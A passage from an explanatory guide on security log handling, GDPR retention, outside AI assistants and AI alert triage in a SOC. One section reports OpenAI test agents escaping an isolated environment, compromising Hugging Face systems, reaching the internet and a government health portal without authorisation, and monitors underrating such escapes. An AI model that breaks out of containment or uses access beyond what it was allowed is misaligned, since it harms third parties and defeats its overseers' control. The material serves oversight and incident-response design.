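| Tokenisation, with no way back | "U-4821" every time | Follow one account through all the logs without learning whose it is |
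| Reversible pseudonymisation | "U-4821" every time | Follow the account and, with permission, recover "mtan" |

The earlier password-spraying rule failed because masking replaced every account name with "USER". If each account had had its own token, the rule would have counted 200 accounts and raised the alert without any analyst needing a name. But somebody needs the name to suspend an account or telephone its owner. With reversible pseudonymisation, the company therefore has to decide who may look up a token, for what reason, and who can do it overnight.

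A pipeline can keep a table of random tokens, or compute each token with a hash function, which turns a value into a code that nobody can directly turn back. A plain hash gives poor protection because a computer can hash every likely value and look for a match, even for all of the roughly 4.3 billion IP addresses of the older, shorter type. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this for anyone who lacks the key. But anyone with both the key and the staff list can hash all 2,000 names at the wholesaler in a moment, so the company shouldn't describe its keyed hashes as anonymous while it keeps the key.

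Masking IP addresses can hide which ones belong to the same network, which investigators want to know. A method called CryptoPAn preserves this information. If two addresses begin with the same 24 bits, their replacements also share their first 24 bits, so an investigator can still see that 40 attempts came from one network. Aghili and colleagues note that attackers can exploit this kind of scheme. An attacker who sends recognisable traffic to the company and later obtains the masked logs can find his own records in them and start working out other addresses.

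Replaced addresses also no longer match published lists of malicious addresses. The pipeline can check addresses against these lists before replacing them, but an address may be added to a list six months after the attack. The team can then search the old logs for it only if someone kept the key, which the team needs to convert the new list.

The wholesaler might sensibly mask passwords and access keys irreversibly, leaving a note to show where each one was, and replace user names with reversible tokens. Investigators rarely need the password itself, but they nearly always need to know whose account it was.

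### Who has a say, and who decides

Even if a detector found every user name, the company would still have to decide whether to keep them. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and Article 5(1)(e) prohibits keeping it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Neither provision sets a number of days. But Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest for processing personal data, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

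Article 33 normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the authority after a breach, and the company must state, where possible, roughly how many people are affected. A wholesaler that discarded its file-access records to protect privacy may be unable to show whose files the intruder opened, and may have to warn everybody.

Contracts also set rules for keeping and sharing data. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, binds merchants through their contracts and requires 12 months of audit logs for the systems it covers, with the latest three months immediately available. A customer's contract may forbid the wholesaler from passing that customer's data to a new subcontractor.

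At the wholesaler, several people have standing in these choices for different reasons:

- The head of security operations can explain which investigations would fail without the data.
- The general counsel knows the contracts and any lawsuit that forbids deletion.
- The finance director pays for storage and can set a budget, but a budget alone doesn't show which records are dispensable.
- The data protection officer advises, and under Article 38(3) reports to the highest level of management and may not receive instructions on how to do the job.
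- The staff are the people in the logs. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

The head of data governance decides on masking, and the general counsel decides on deletion. The chief information security officer settles most disagreements between owners, but is not neutral when the security team's need for evidence conflicts with privacy law. The board member named in the responsibility table should settle those disputes. If the board member does not follow the data protection officer's advice, the company should record the reason.

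When the two sides care about different fields, as they often do, both can get most of what they want. The company could keep full login records for 30 days, then replace the names with tokens and keep the rest for a year. The tokenised records remain personal data for as long as the company can link the tokens back to names. Even after it destroys the key, a record may still identify one person, such as the only employee who logs in from Lisbon at five in the morning.

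### An intrusion found on day 183

Retention periods are easier to discuss with figures on how long breaches take to identify. IBM's annual study of breached organisations, a common source, put the average at 204 days in 2023 and 194 in 2024, according to IT Brew (2024). The latest figures, from 602 organisations, are 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

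Suppose the wholesaler keeps logs for 90 days and an intruder gets in on day 0. When the breach is discovered on day 183, the oldest log is from day 93, so the record of the login or email that let the intruder in is gone, along with everything else from the first 93 days. If nobody stops the deletion, then by day 247, when the average company has contained the breach, the oldest log is from day 157 and only 26 days of logs from before the discovery remain. Whoever opens an investigation should be able to suspend deletion immediately, without waiting to hear from the general counsel.

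Detection times vary widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders who used malware called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400. Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that sells security services, draws on its own cases, whereas IBM's study uses interviews. IBM's figure is also a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise considerably.

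The table gives the days of evidence already lost on the day of discovery.

| Intrusion found after | With 90 days of logs | With 180 days | With 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Mandiant's median) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 122 days (Mandiant's median for espionage) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 183 days (IBM's mean) | 93 | 3 | 0 |
| 400 days (roughly BRICKSTORM) | 310 | 220 | 35 |

Keeping logs for 90 days is enough for the typical case in Mandiant's files, but with a slow, careful intruder the company would lose the record of how the intrusion began, which it needs to close the way in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for well over 90 days. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies gave similar advice in their 2024 guidance on event logging, warning that default retention periods are often too short and that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months.

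The US government, by contrast, has recently shortened the time federal agencies must keep logs. Its 2021 memorandum M-21-31 required them to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. The White House budget office rescinded it on 22 May with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), arguing that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Detection rules can run immediately on searchable logs, while retrievable logs may first have to be fetched from an archive.

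The new memorandum is inconsistent about the six-month minimum. Agencies must eventually reach level 3 of its maturity model, which requires only three months of searchable logs. Six months appears at level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore reach level 3 on time without meeting the six-month minimum. Level 4 is also the only level that mentions approval before logs are retired. It requires "two-gate approvals", presumably two separate sign-offs, though the memorandum doesn't define the term.

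Much of the detail, including guidance on keeping unlawfully collected data out of logs, depends on a reference architecture that CISA had 90 days to write. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned withdrawing the old rules before the new ones were ready. The memorandum does require each agency to write a logging plan. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes this as a task for the agency's chief information security officer, which at least gives the plan an identifiable author.

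These rules don't bind a European wholesaler, but they're a useful comparison when it has to justify how long it keeps its logs. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of this kind for six months to a year, which is close to the American figure.

The wholesaler can control storage costs and still keep some sources longer than others. At 500 bytes a record, its 72 million daily records take up about 36 gigabytes, so 90 days need 3.2 terabytes and a year needs 13.1. If login, DNS and file-access records make up a fifth of the total, keeping only those for a year and everything else for 90 days needs about 5.2 terabytes. Separate periods are also easier to defend under the GDPR, because the general counsel can give a specific reason for each source instead of saying the records might be needed, which would justify keeping anything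 forever.

### Sending logs to an outside AI model

An AI assistant can copy personal data out of the logs without anyone thinking of it as a transfer. Suppose an analyst asks Microsoft Security Copilot to summarise the incident on the payroll clerk's laptop. The product uses the analyst's permissions to retrieve the relevant records and passes them to a language model in a Microsoft data centre. It then stores the question, the retrieved information and the answer.

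In 2026 Microsoft began including the product in its E5 licence, a package that many large companies already have, with what it calls "zero-click activation". Microsoft's notice promised each customer a message seven days before activation and another on the day, and here too a customer that doesn't respond is treated as having consented.

Two settings control whether Microsoft may use what customers enter. One lets its staff review data to check the product's performance, and the other lets Microsoft use the data, again with human review, to build its own security AI model. Microsoft's page on automatic activation lists both as off by default. An older Microsoft page, which still uses the former name Copilot for Security, says sharing is on by default. The two pages may describe different ways of setting up the product, so the newer default may not apply to a company that installed it by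 hand some time ago. Its administrator can check the owner settings in a few minutes.

If sharing is on, Microsoft may store the data outside the customer's home region, and its evaluation team keeps it for 90 days. Microsoft says it doesn't pass the data to OpenAI or use it to train the underlying OpenAI models. The older page says in one place that Microsoft deletes shared data within 30 days after a customer opts out, but in another that it keeps the data for up to 180 days. *Microsoft Security Copilot* (Bennett, 2026), an article for the consultancy Bridewell, repeats the 180-day figure and advises turning both settings off unless the company has documented a business decision to share.

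A third setting is on by default and may matter more. It lets Security Copilot retrieve data from Microsoft 365 services through Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. That can include alerts about employees whom the company suspects of leaking data, messages flagged for breaking its rules, and documents collected for a lawsuit. An analyst sees only what her own permissions allow, but copies of that material can then be stored in a second system with its own retention periods.

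According to Microsoft's compliance answers, when a user deletes a session, the data stays in the live database for 30 days and in logs for up to 90. By default, no Microsoft employee can read the database, though an on-call engineer can get access with approval. For automatically activated customers who store their data in the EU, Microsoft also processes prompts there. For other customers, it may use data centres in the US, the UK, the EU or Australia and New Zealand. The product isn't part of Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, the company's broader commitment to keep European data in Europe.

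At the wholesaler, the chief information security officer decides where logs go and so should own these settings. But anyone with one of nine administrator roles automatically becomes an owner of Security Copilot. One of them is the Intune administrator, who manages laptops and phones and could turn on data sharing without asking. The company can remove these inherited rights and should leave them only with people authorized to make that decision.

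Another option is to replace personal data before sending text to an outside model. *SurrogateShield* (2026) presents a tool that swaps names and other details for stand-ins, then restores the originals in the model's answer. In its developers' own test, no known personal data reached the model in 1,124 queries. A sample of that size can't rule out a leak rate of up to about 0.3%, and the queries were not security logs. Substitution also can't protect anything the detector misses. It works well for a question such as "which account failed 40 times?" and badly where the model needs the real value, for example to recognise a domain name that criminals have used before.

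Stand-ins can also affect whether data legally counts as personal. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. It stays personal data for the wholesaler, who holds the key.

### Processors and impact assessments

If an AI vendor acts as the wholesaler's processor, Article 28 requires a contract between them. The vendor may act only on the wholesaler's documented instructions, must keep the data secure, needs permission to bring in subcontractors, must delete or return the data when the service ends, and must allow audits. The chief information security officer should compare the product's settings with this contract. For example, an instruction to summarise incidents doesn't obviously cover using the data to train the vendor's next model.

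Such training could also make the vendor a controller. Microsoft says its sharing settings don't alter its rights or responsibilities under its data protection agreement, but under the GDPR a company's role depends on what it actually does with data. A customer that wants to share should take legal advice on this first, and needs its own lawful basis for handing over its employees' records. Microsoft also says it doesn't determine whether a customer's data falls under a particular law, so the customer has to check this itself.

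Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if it uses new technology. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The controller must also seek the data protection officer's advice. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before the processing starts.

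In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that list nine warning signs and suggest that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Sending the login and browsing records of 2,000 employees to an AI model plausibly involves three: systematic monitoring, people with less power than whoever holds their data, and an innovative use of technology. The wholesaler should therefore assume it needs an assessment, and revisit it when the risk changes, for instance when the vendor adds an agent that can search mailboxes.

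Seven days' notice is unlikely to be enough to finish the assessment. Until it is finished, the chief information security officer can switch off access to Microsoft 365 data, confirm that both sharing settings are off, and tell analysts not to paste log records into the product.

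## Rating alerts and containing attacks

Filtering, translation and masking determine which records reach the SIEM. When a detection rule matches some of them, an AI agent may be the first to review the resulting alert. Many agents can close an alert without telling anyone, so a person may never review it.

### From alert to verdict

The alert about the payroll clerk's login at 2:14 a.m. contains only the name of the rule, the account, the laptop, the source address and the time. The agent has to choose what else to look up. It might search the SIEM for the address, to see whether anyone has used it to try other accounts, and then for the clerk's earlier logins, to see whether she has worked at night before. It might count how often the rule fires on an ordinary night, or check the address against a list of known malicious ones. After each result, it either runs another search or stops. When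 it stops, it writes a verdict with its reasons and rates the alert. It then closes the alert, passes it to an analyst or proposes containment, such as suspending the account.

Some systems divide this work among several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent picks the line of investigation, others collect evidence from the SIEM and outside sources, and another weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict. In either design, the verdict depends on which searches the software ran and when it stopped, and an analyst can't see this by reading only the verdict.

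### What a rating sets in motion

A rating looks like a description of an alert, but it also works as an instruction. The wholesaler might connect its ratings to these consequences:

| Rating | What happens to the evidence | Who looks | Who else hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Logs expire after 90 days as usual | Nobody | Nobody |
| Medium | Logs expire after 90 days as usual | An analyst, when the queue allows | Nobody |
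| High | The agent copies the laptop's memory and suspends deletion of related logs | The on-call analyst, immediately | Head of security operations |
| Critical | As for high | The on-call analyst and a deputy | General counsel and data protection officer too |

Suppose the agent rates the clerk's login low because she has worked late before. The contents of the laptop's memory, which might have shown an intruder's program, are lost when she switches the machine off. The login records are deleted three months later. If an intruder did get in, nobody considers whether the company has to notify the data protection authority, because nobody knows about the intrusion.

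Closing the alert is therefore as much a decision as suspending the account, although it causes no outage for anyone to complain about. Someone owns that decision only if a person with authority chose the rule for closing alerts and understood these consequences. If the vendor set the rule and the wholesaler never looked at it, nobody has made the decision when the rule closes an alert about a real attack.

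### How often AI triage is wrong

An agent can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish between these errors. If one alert in a hundred is real, an agent that closes every alert is 99% accurate but misses every attack.

In the most detailed recent test, reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents had to find their own evidence. The researchers compared five common designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest makes up to three searches and then answers. The others search for longer, take a vote among several runs, or review their own answers. The researchers then built a sixth system, AIDA, in which one agent investigates and reaches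 a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a separate test of one agent on 794 cases, averaged over ten runs. The table shows both kinds of error. Some of the counts for the first test are calculated from its published rates.

| System | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest of the five designs | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
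| Weakest of the five, which questions its own answer | 158 of 225 (70%) | 69 of 1,022 (7%) |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| AIDA on a second set of logs | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 317 (0.6%) |
| The agent in SIR-Bench | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |

If a SOC got 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, and these rates carried over, the agent in SIR-Bench would miss an attack about every three days and send analysts about 264 false alarms a day. The simplest design would miss four attacks a day and send one false alarm. Analysts would probably prefer the simplest design, but it is much more dangerous.

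*SIR-Bench* reports that experienced analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Its agent appears to do better on the first measure and about as well on the second. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from general operational data, not from analysts who worked on the same cases. The agent's results also varied by type of alert. For password guessing, it caught over 99% of attacks but failed to reject 39% of false alarms, so a clerk who had only forgotten her password could be treated as an attacker.

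The 40% in the first test is less alarming than it sounds, since nearly all the attack alerts came from automated scans of a web server. Many SOCs would deliberately ignore such scans because they never stop. AIDA's 3% may give too much reassurance, because AIDA missed one of the only two alerts, out of 225, that showed the intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. Two alerts are far too few to give a rate, but an owner would care about them most.

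Other tests are smaller or measure something else. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues gave 11 models 25 incidents to investigate in depth. On average, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correctly answered about 80% of the questions on an incident, against 58% for the older GPT-4o. But Claude answered every question correctly in only eight incidents, and GPT-5 in only five. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may do better. The same team's alert test had 135 alerts, and one of its two data sets contained just five real attacks, so missing one would lower the share caught in that set by 20 percentage points. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a perfect score for its triage agent, but the test used only six invented alerts, and the agent beat a simple set of rules by one alert.

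None of these tests measured an agent on a company's live alerts. The owner can ask a vendor for both error rates on her own past alerts, for each type of alert she might let the agent close.

### Empty searches and second opinions

Tsegai and colleagues also examined why agents closed real attacks. One of the five designs, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 30% of attacks when at least one search found records and 99% when none did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, but it can also mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled an account name. In this test, a better search could have found the logs. In a company whose pipeline has discarded some of its DNS logs, even a perfect search may find nothing, and the agent may take that as evidence that no attack occurred.

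Having the same agent review its own verdicts made results worse. One design that did this corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. AIDA's separate judge changed 31 verdicts, all correctly. Every change stopped a false alarm, so the judge never caught an attack that the first agent wanted to close. On a smaller set with 54 attacks, the first agent working alone missed four, and so did the full system. The low miss rate therefore seems to come mainly from how the first agent searched. Its instructions were to treat an empty result as an open question unless it supported a harmless explanation.

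An owner can set a similar rule for any agent. If its searches find nothing, the agent may close the alert only after confirming that the source was sending records at the time. AIDA as a whole ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before passing one on. That ratio is sensible because an analyst can still correct a mistake about an alert that reaches the queue.

### The argument over speed

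People who want agents to contain attacks alone point to how fast intruders move. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. The average for criminal intruders fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the change a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion.

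Exaforce makes the same case in its Help Net Security article, arguing that waiting leaves alerts uninvestigated while attackers use AI to move faster. It says one customer cut its average investigation time by 95%. Both companies sell products that respond to attacks, so they gain when customers believe people are too slow.

Supporters of human approval argue that software lacks information about how important a machine is to the business. *AgentSOC* (2026) criticises playbooks for running fixed steps without weighing their consequences, and warns that language models may recommend unsafe containment. A payroll manager knows that salaries go out tomorrow, but that may not be recorded anywhere the agent can search. These supporters have commercial interests too. Companies that sell analysts' time, train analysts or make tools built around human approval benefit if customers think a person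 is indispensable, and SOC staff have jobs to protect.

Tsegai and colleagues suggest that agents could look up some of the missing context, such as account roles, the purpose of each machine and approved maintenance. With access to the payroll calendar, an agent could also learn when salaries are due. But somebody would still have to weigh a day's delay in paying salaries against the risk of an intruder.

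Going by the speed figures, an analyst also has time to decide more often than CrowdStrike's headline suggests. AIDA took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert. If an alert fires five minutes after the break-in and an agent handles it that fast, the analyst still has more than 20 minutes to act before the average criminal moves to another machine. The analyst has no chance of stopping the 27-second intruder in time, and a fast agent doesn't help in either case if no alert fires.

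The two sides' positions are closer than their marketing makes them look. Exaforce recommends keeping people in charge of the decisions with the gravest consequences, and few defenders of human approval would wake someone to approve isolating a single infected laptop. They disagree about which decisions between these extremes need a person's approval, and simple arithmetic helps answer that.

### A threshold for acting at once

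Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C the cost of containing a machine when there is no attack, and L the loss from waiting when there is one. Acting at once costs (1 − p)C on average, because the money is wasted only if the alert is false. Waiting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose an intruder with time to spread would cost the wholesaler $500,000. If isolating an ordinary workstation by mistake would cost $500 in lost work, the threshold for isolating it is 500 / 500,500, or about 0.1%. If isolating the payment server by mistake would cost $200,000 in lost sales, its threshold is 200,000 / 700,000, or about 29%. An alert with a 5% chance of being real therefore justifies isolating the workstation immediately but not the server.

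Whoever sets C and L decides in advance what the agent will do, so the threshold is a form of standing delegation. The head of security operations can estimate L but probably not C, because she doesn't run the shop and won't have to explain the lost sales. The sales director should supply C.

Similar reasoning applies to closing an alert. Suppose an analyst's ten minutes cost $20 and missing the attack would cost $500,000. Checking the alert is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 20 / 500,000, or 0.004%. Of the alerts that AIDA closed, 0.7% were attacks, which would be far too many in this case. For a routine scan that might cost the company $1,000 if missed, the threshold is 2%, so closing alerts with a 0.7% chance of being attacks is reasonable. A single confidence level for closing every type of alert will therefore be wrong for some types.

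### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs a probability, and an agent's stated confidence may not be one. In an example from Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA's first agent detected seven successful logins to one account in three minutes and reported 95% confidence that they were an attack. The logins were harmless, and the other two agents overruled it. On the payment server, a system that acted on the first agent's number would have stopped sales unnecessarily. The team can check an agent's numbers against past cases. Of the alerts that the agent rated at 30%, roughly three in ten should have been real.

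L also depends on how long the company waits. Suppose an analyst on shift answers within a few minutes, and an attack would spread in that time in only one case out of ten. The expected loss from waiting falls to $50,000, and the payment server's threshold rises from 29% to 80%. So if an alert at noon has a 50% chance of being real, the company should wait for the analyst. The same alert justifies isolating the server at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to answer it.

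At a threshold of 0.1%, the agent would isolate a workstation over an alert with a 0.2% chance of being real. If a faulty detection rule produces 200 such alerts in one morning, the agent isolates 200 workstations, most likely without stopping any attack. That could close an office and cost much more than $500 per workstation, so the owner should cap how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour.

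The formula also assumes that acting at once prevents the whole loss and that there are only two choices, but there is often a less disruptive third one. The system could make the clerk confirm her login on her phone, which takes her half a minute and stops an intruder who has only her password. It could also block the server's connections to other machines inside the company while leaving payments running.

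An intruder who knows a fixed threshold could also exploit it, by trying to provoke alerts on the wholesaler's payment server until the agent takes it offline. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. A hospital shouldn't put a price on isolating a patient monitor and let an agent weigh that against the cost of a data leak.

### OpenAI's alerts in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People at OpenAI had received several signals before that, so the case shows what can happen between an alert and a decision to stop.

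OpenAI gives the sequence in its August technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and added restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert, on 19 July, led it to investigate.

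Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

Nobody decided to lose the wholesaler's file-read records, whereas in June people looked at the alert, considered stopping the test and advised against it. But it isn't clear that they could see the likely consequences, which is the second condition for a decision. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of what the agents were doing, although another team had seen part of it in May. The alert was also unusually hard to rate, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The report says the staff "advised", but not who had the authority to accept or overrule their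 advice.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test carried on because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. The company also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. These are the right decisions to assign, but the report refers to teams and doesn't name a role for each one.

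The new rules were soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training contacted a public chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such case OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But an automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under the 30-minute rule, the pause should have come about two hours sooner. The published accounts don't separate the time spent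 deciding to stop the run from the time spent stopping it.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found similar cases that its monitoring had rated too low in severity. In some of them, the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, and the system treated this as evidence that the agent had failed to get out. A SOC could make the same mistake by rating a break-in low because the intruder left without any files.

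Telling the people affected added a further delay. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. According to Mediafax, OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August and informed the government 30 days later, on 10 September. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework that at least identifies who decides whether to investigate an incident further. Researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who make that decision, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

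*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start when the instruction to stop is given, so the system won't help much if people again take two hours to give it. Monitoring software can also give the instruction, which removes that delay and makes the choice of what triggers a stop more important. OpenAI says that when it replayed the July incident, its new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied, and an early alert had not been enough in June.

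### When nobody answers

If an agent proposes to isolate the payment server at 3 a.m. and the on-call analyst doesn't pick up, the system needs a default response, even if that is to do nothing. The owner should choose it beforehand. A pause in this case would be a limited hold that a person can lift, such as blocking new connections to the server for an hour.

| Default | While nobody answers | Main danger | Where it fits |
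|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing changes | The attack spreads | Costly containment with weak evidence; any deletion of logs |
| Pause | A limited hold, then another call | The hold is too weak, or nobody lifts it | Uncertain alerts on important machines |
| Act | Full containment | An outage over a false alarm | Ordinary workstations; strong evidence of a fast attack |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule pauses experiments, which suits research because a delay usually harms nobody outside the company. Thirty minutes would be too long for many SOC alerts, since the average criminal in CrowdStrike's figures would already have reached a second machine. A SOC might allow five minutes for the analyst and five more for a deputy before the default takes effect. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically, rather than just pausing them, if the people it pages do not respond within a short period.

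Raj reports that if Control Room goes down, it blocks every request to the research models. The wholesaler could apply the same rule to its own AI agents, so that they could not change anything until monitoring returned. Applying it to the payment server, however, would stop sales every time the monitoring software crashed. Agents can also lose a data source, and Exaforce sensibly advises buyers to ask whether theirs would pause or carry on.

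Closing an alert needs a stricter default than containing an attack. If an agent proposes to close the clerk's alert and nobody replies, the alert should stay open and move to the next shift, because a mistaken closure may draw no complaints, unlike a mistaken isolation, which will draw them in the morning. If three shifts in a row hand over the same alert, that is a sign that the SOC has too few analysts or too many alerts, and someone should tell the head of security operations.

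A default of acting or pausing when nobody answers a call is consistent with the principle that silence isn't consent, provided that the owner chose the default knowing that this would sometimes happen. The decision is then hers, and the incident record should name her, not the analyst who missed the call, as the person who made it.

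## Making human approval a real decision

A default response covers the nights when nobody answers the agent's call, but somebody can also answer without making a real decision. Suppose the agent proposes to suspend the payroll clerk's account and the on-call analyst presses "approve" four seconds later. She had the authority to refuse, and the record carries her name. But in four seconds she could read little more than the agent's one-line summary. She had no time to choose otherwise and couldn't see how the suspension would affect the next day's salaries. She therefore fails two parts of the four-part test, although anyone who reads the record later will assume that she made the decision.

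Automation bias makes people likely to approve a machine's recommendation without really deciding. An analyst may act on the machine's wrong advice, or overlook an attack because the machine didn't report it. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, as the AI company Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An analyst who rarely investigates alerts herself also gradually loses skill and becomes worse at telling when the machine has investigated one badly.

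For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost every interview. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, people start skipping reviews because that's easier, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but a company could lose its human review in the way the manager described without ever deciding to drop it.

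### How many alerts a team can review

If a security team receives 4,484 alerts a day and has ten analysts who can each spend six hours on them, each alert gets about 48 seconds. Mohsin and colleagues cite that daily figure, which appears to come from *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), a report by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. The survey behind it covered 2,000 analysts, according to GlobeNewswire's *Research Reveals Significant Disconnect* (2023).

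Vectra AI's newer surveys give lower numbers. Techzine reports 3,832 alerts a day for 2024 and 2,992 for 2025, with 63% still unaddressed. In Kohgadai's survey for Prophet Security, the median organisation received about 100 a day, while a few very large ones raised the mean to nearly 1,000. The next table applies each figure to the team of ten.

| Alerts a day | Time for each alert | Share the team could review at ten minutes each |
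|---|---|---|
| 4,484 (Vectra AI, 2023) | 48 seconds | 8% |
| 2,992 (Vectra AI's figure for 2025) | 72 seconds | 12% |
| 1,000 (Kohgadai, mean) | 3.6 minutes | 36% |
| 100 (Kohgadai, median) | 36 minutes | All |

Ten minutes is short, since the median investigation in Kohgadai's survey took about 45. Even so, 57% of respondents said that a person must review every AI verdict before the team closes an alert. A team of ten can do that properly with 100 alerts a day, but with 3,000 it would have only about a minute for each.

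An alert counted as "investigated" may also have had only a very short review. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey, paid for by the vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, and investigated 37% of the alerts. If each of the seven spent six hours a day on investigations alone, they had an average of 94 seconds for each one.

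The team of ten can do 360 ten-minute reviews a day, so the owner has to choose which cases to review. She might allot 800 minutes to 40 proposals for actions that are hard to undo, at 20 minutes each, and 2,000 minutes to 200 alerts the agent can't settle. The remaining 800 minutes would cover a random sample of 80 alerts the agent proposes to close.

With 2,992 alerts a day, the agent closes nearly 2,700 that no person sees. If one closure in 500 were a real attack, the agent would close five or six attacks a day, and the random sample would contain one about every six days. The owner can use the sample to estimate over several months how often the agent is wrong, but most of the errors won't be in it. She has to cover the other closures with a standing delegation and accept the risk knowingly. If people had to approve each one, they would just click quickly through thousands a day.

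### What people do when the AI is wrong

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, that training and instructions don't prevent it, and that it also occurs in teams. People monitored a machine worst when they had other tasks at the same time, as analysts on a night shift usually do.

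Researchers can measure automation bias only if they know when the machine is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. Bono (2025) did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, with 167 professional security analysts. He works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasoning for each email, after learning that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. In each set of 25 emails, Bono had falsified two of the agent's verdicts, labeling one real attack "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious".

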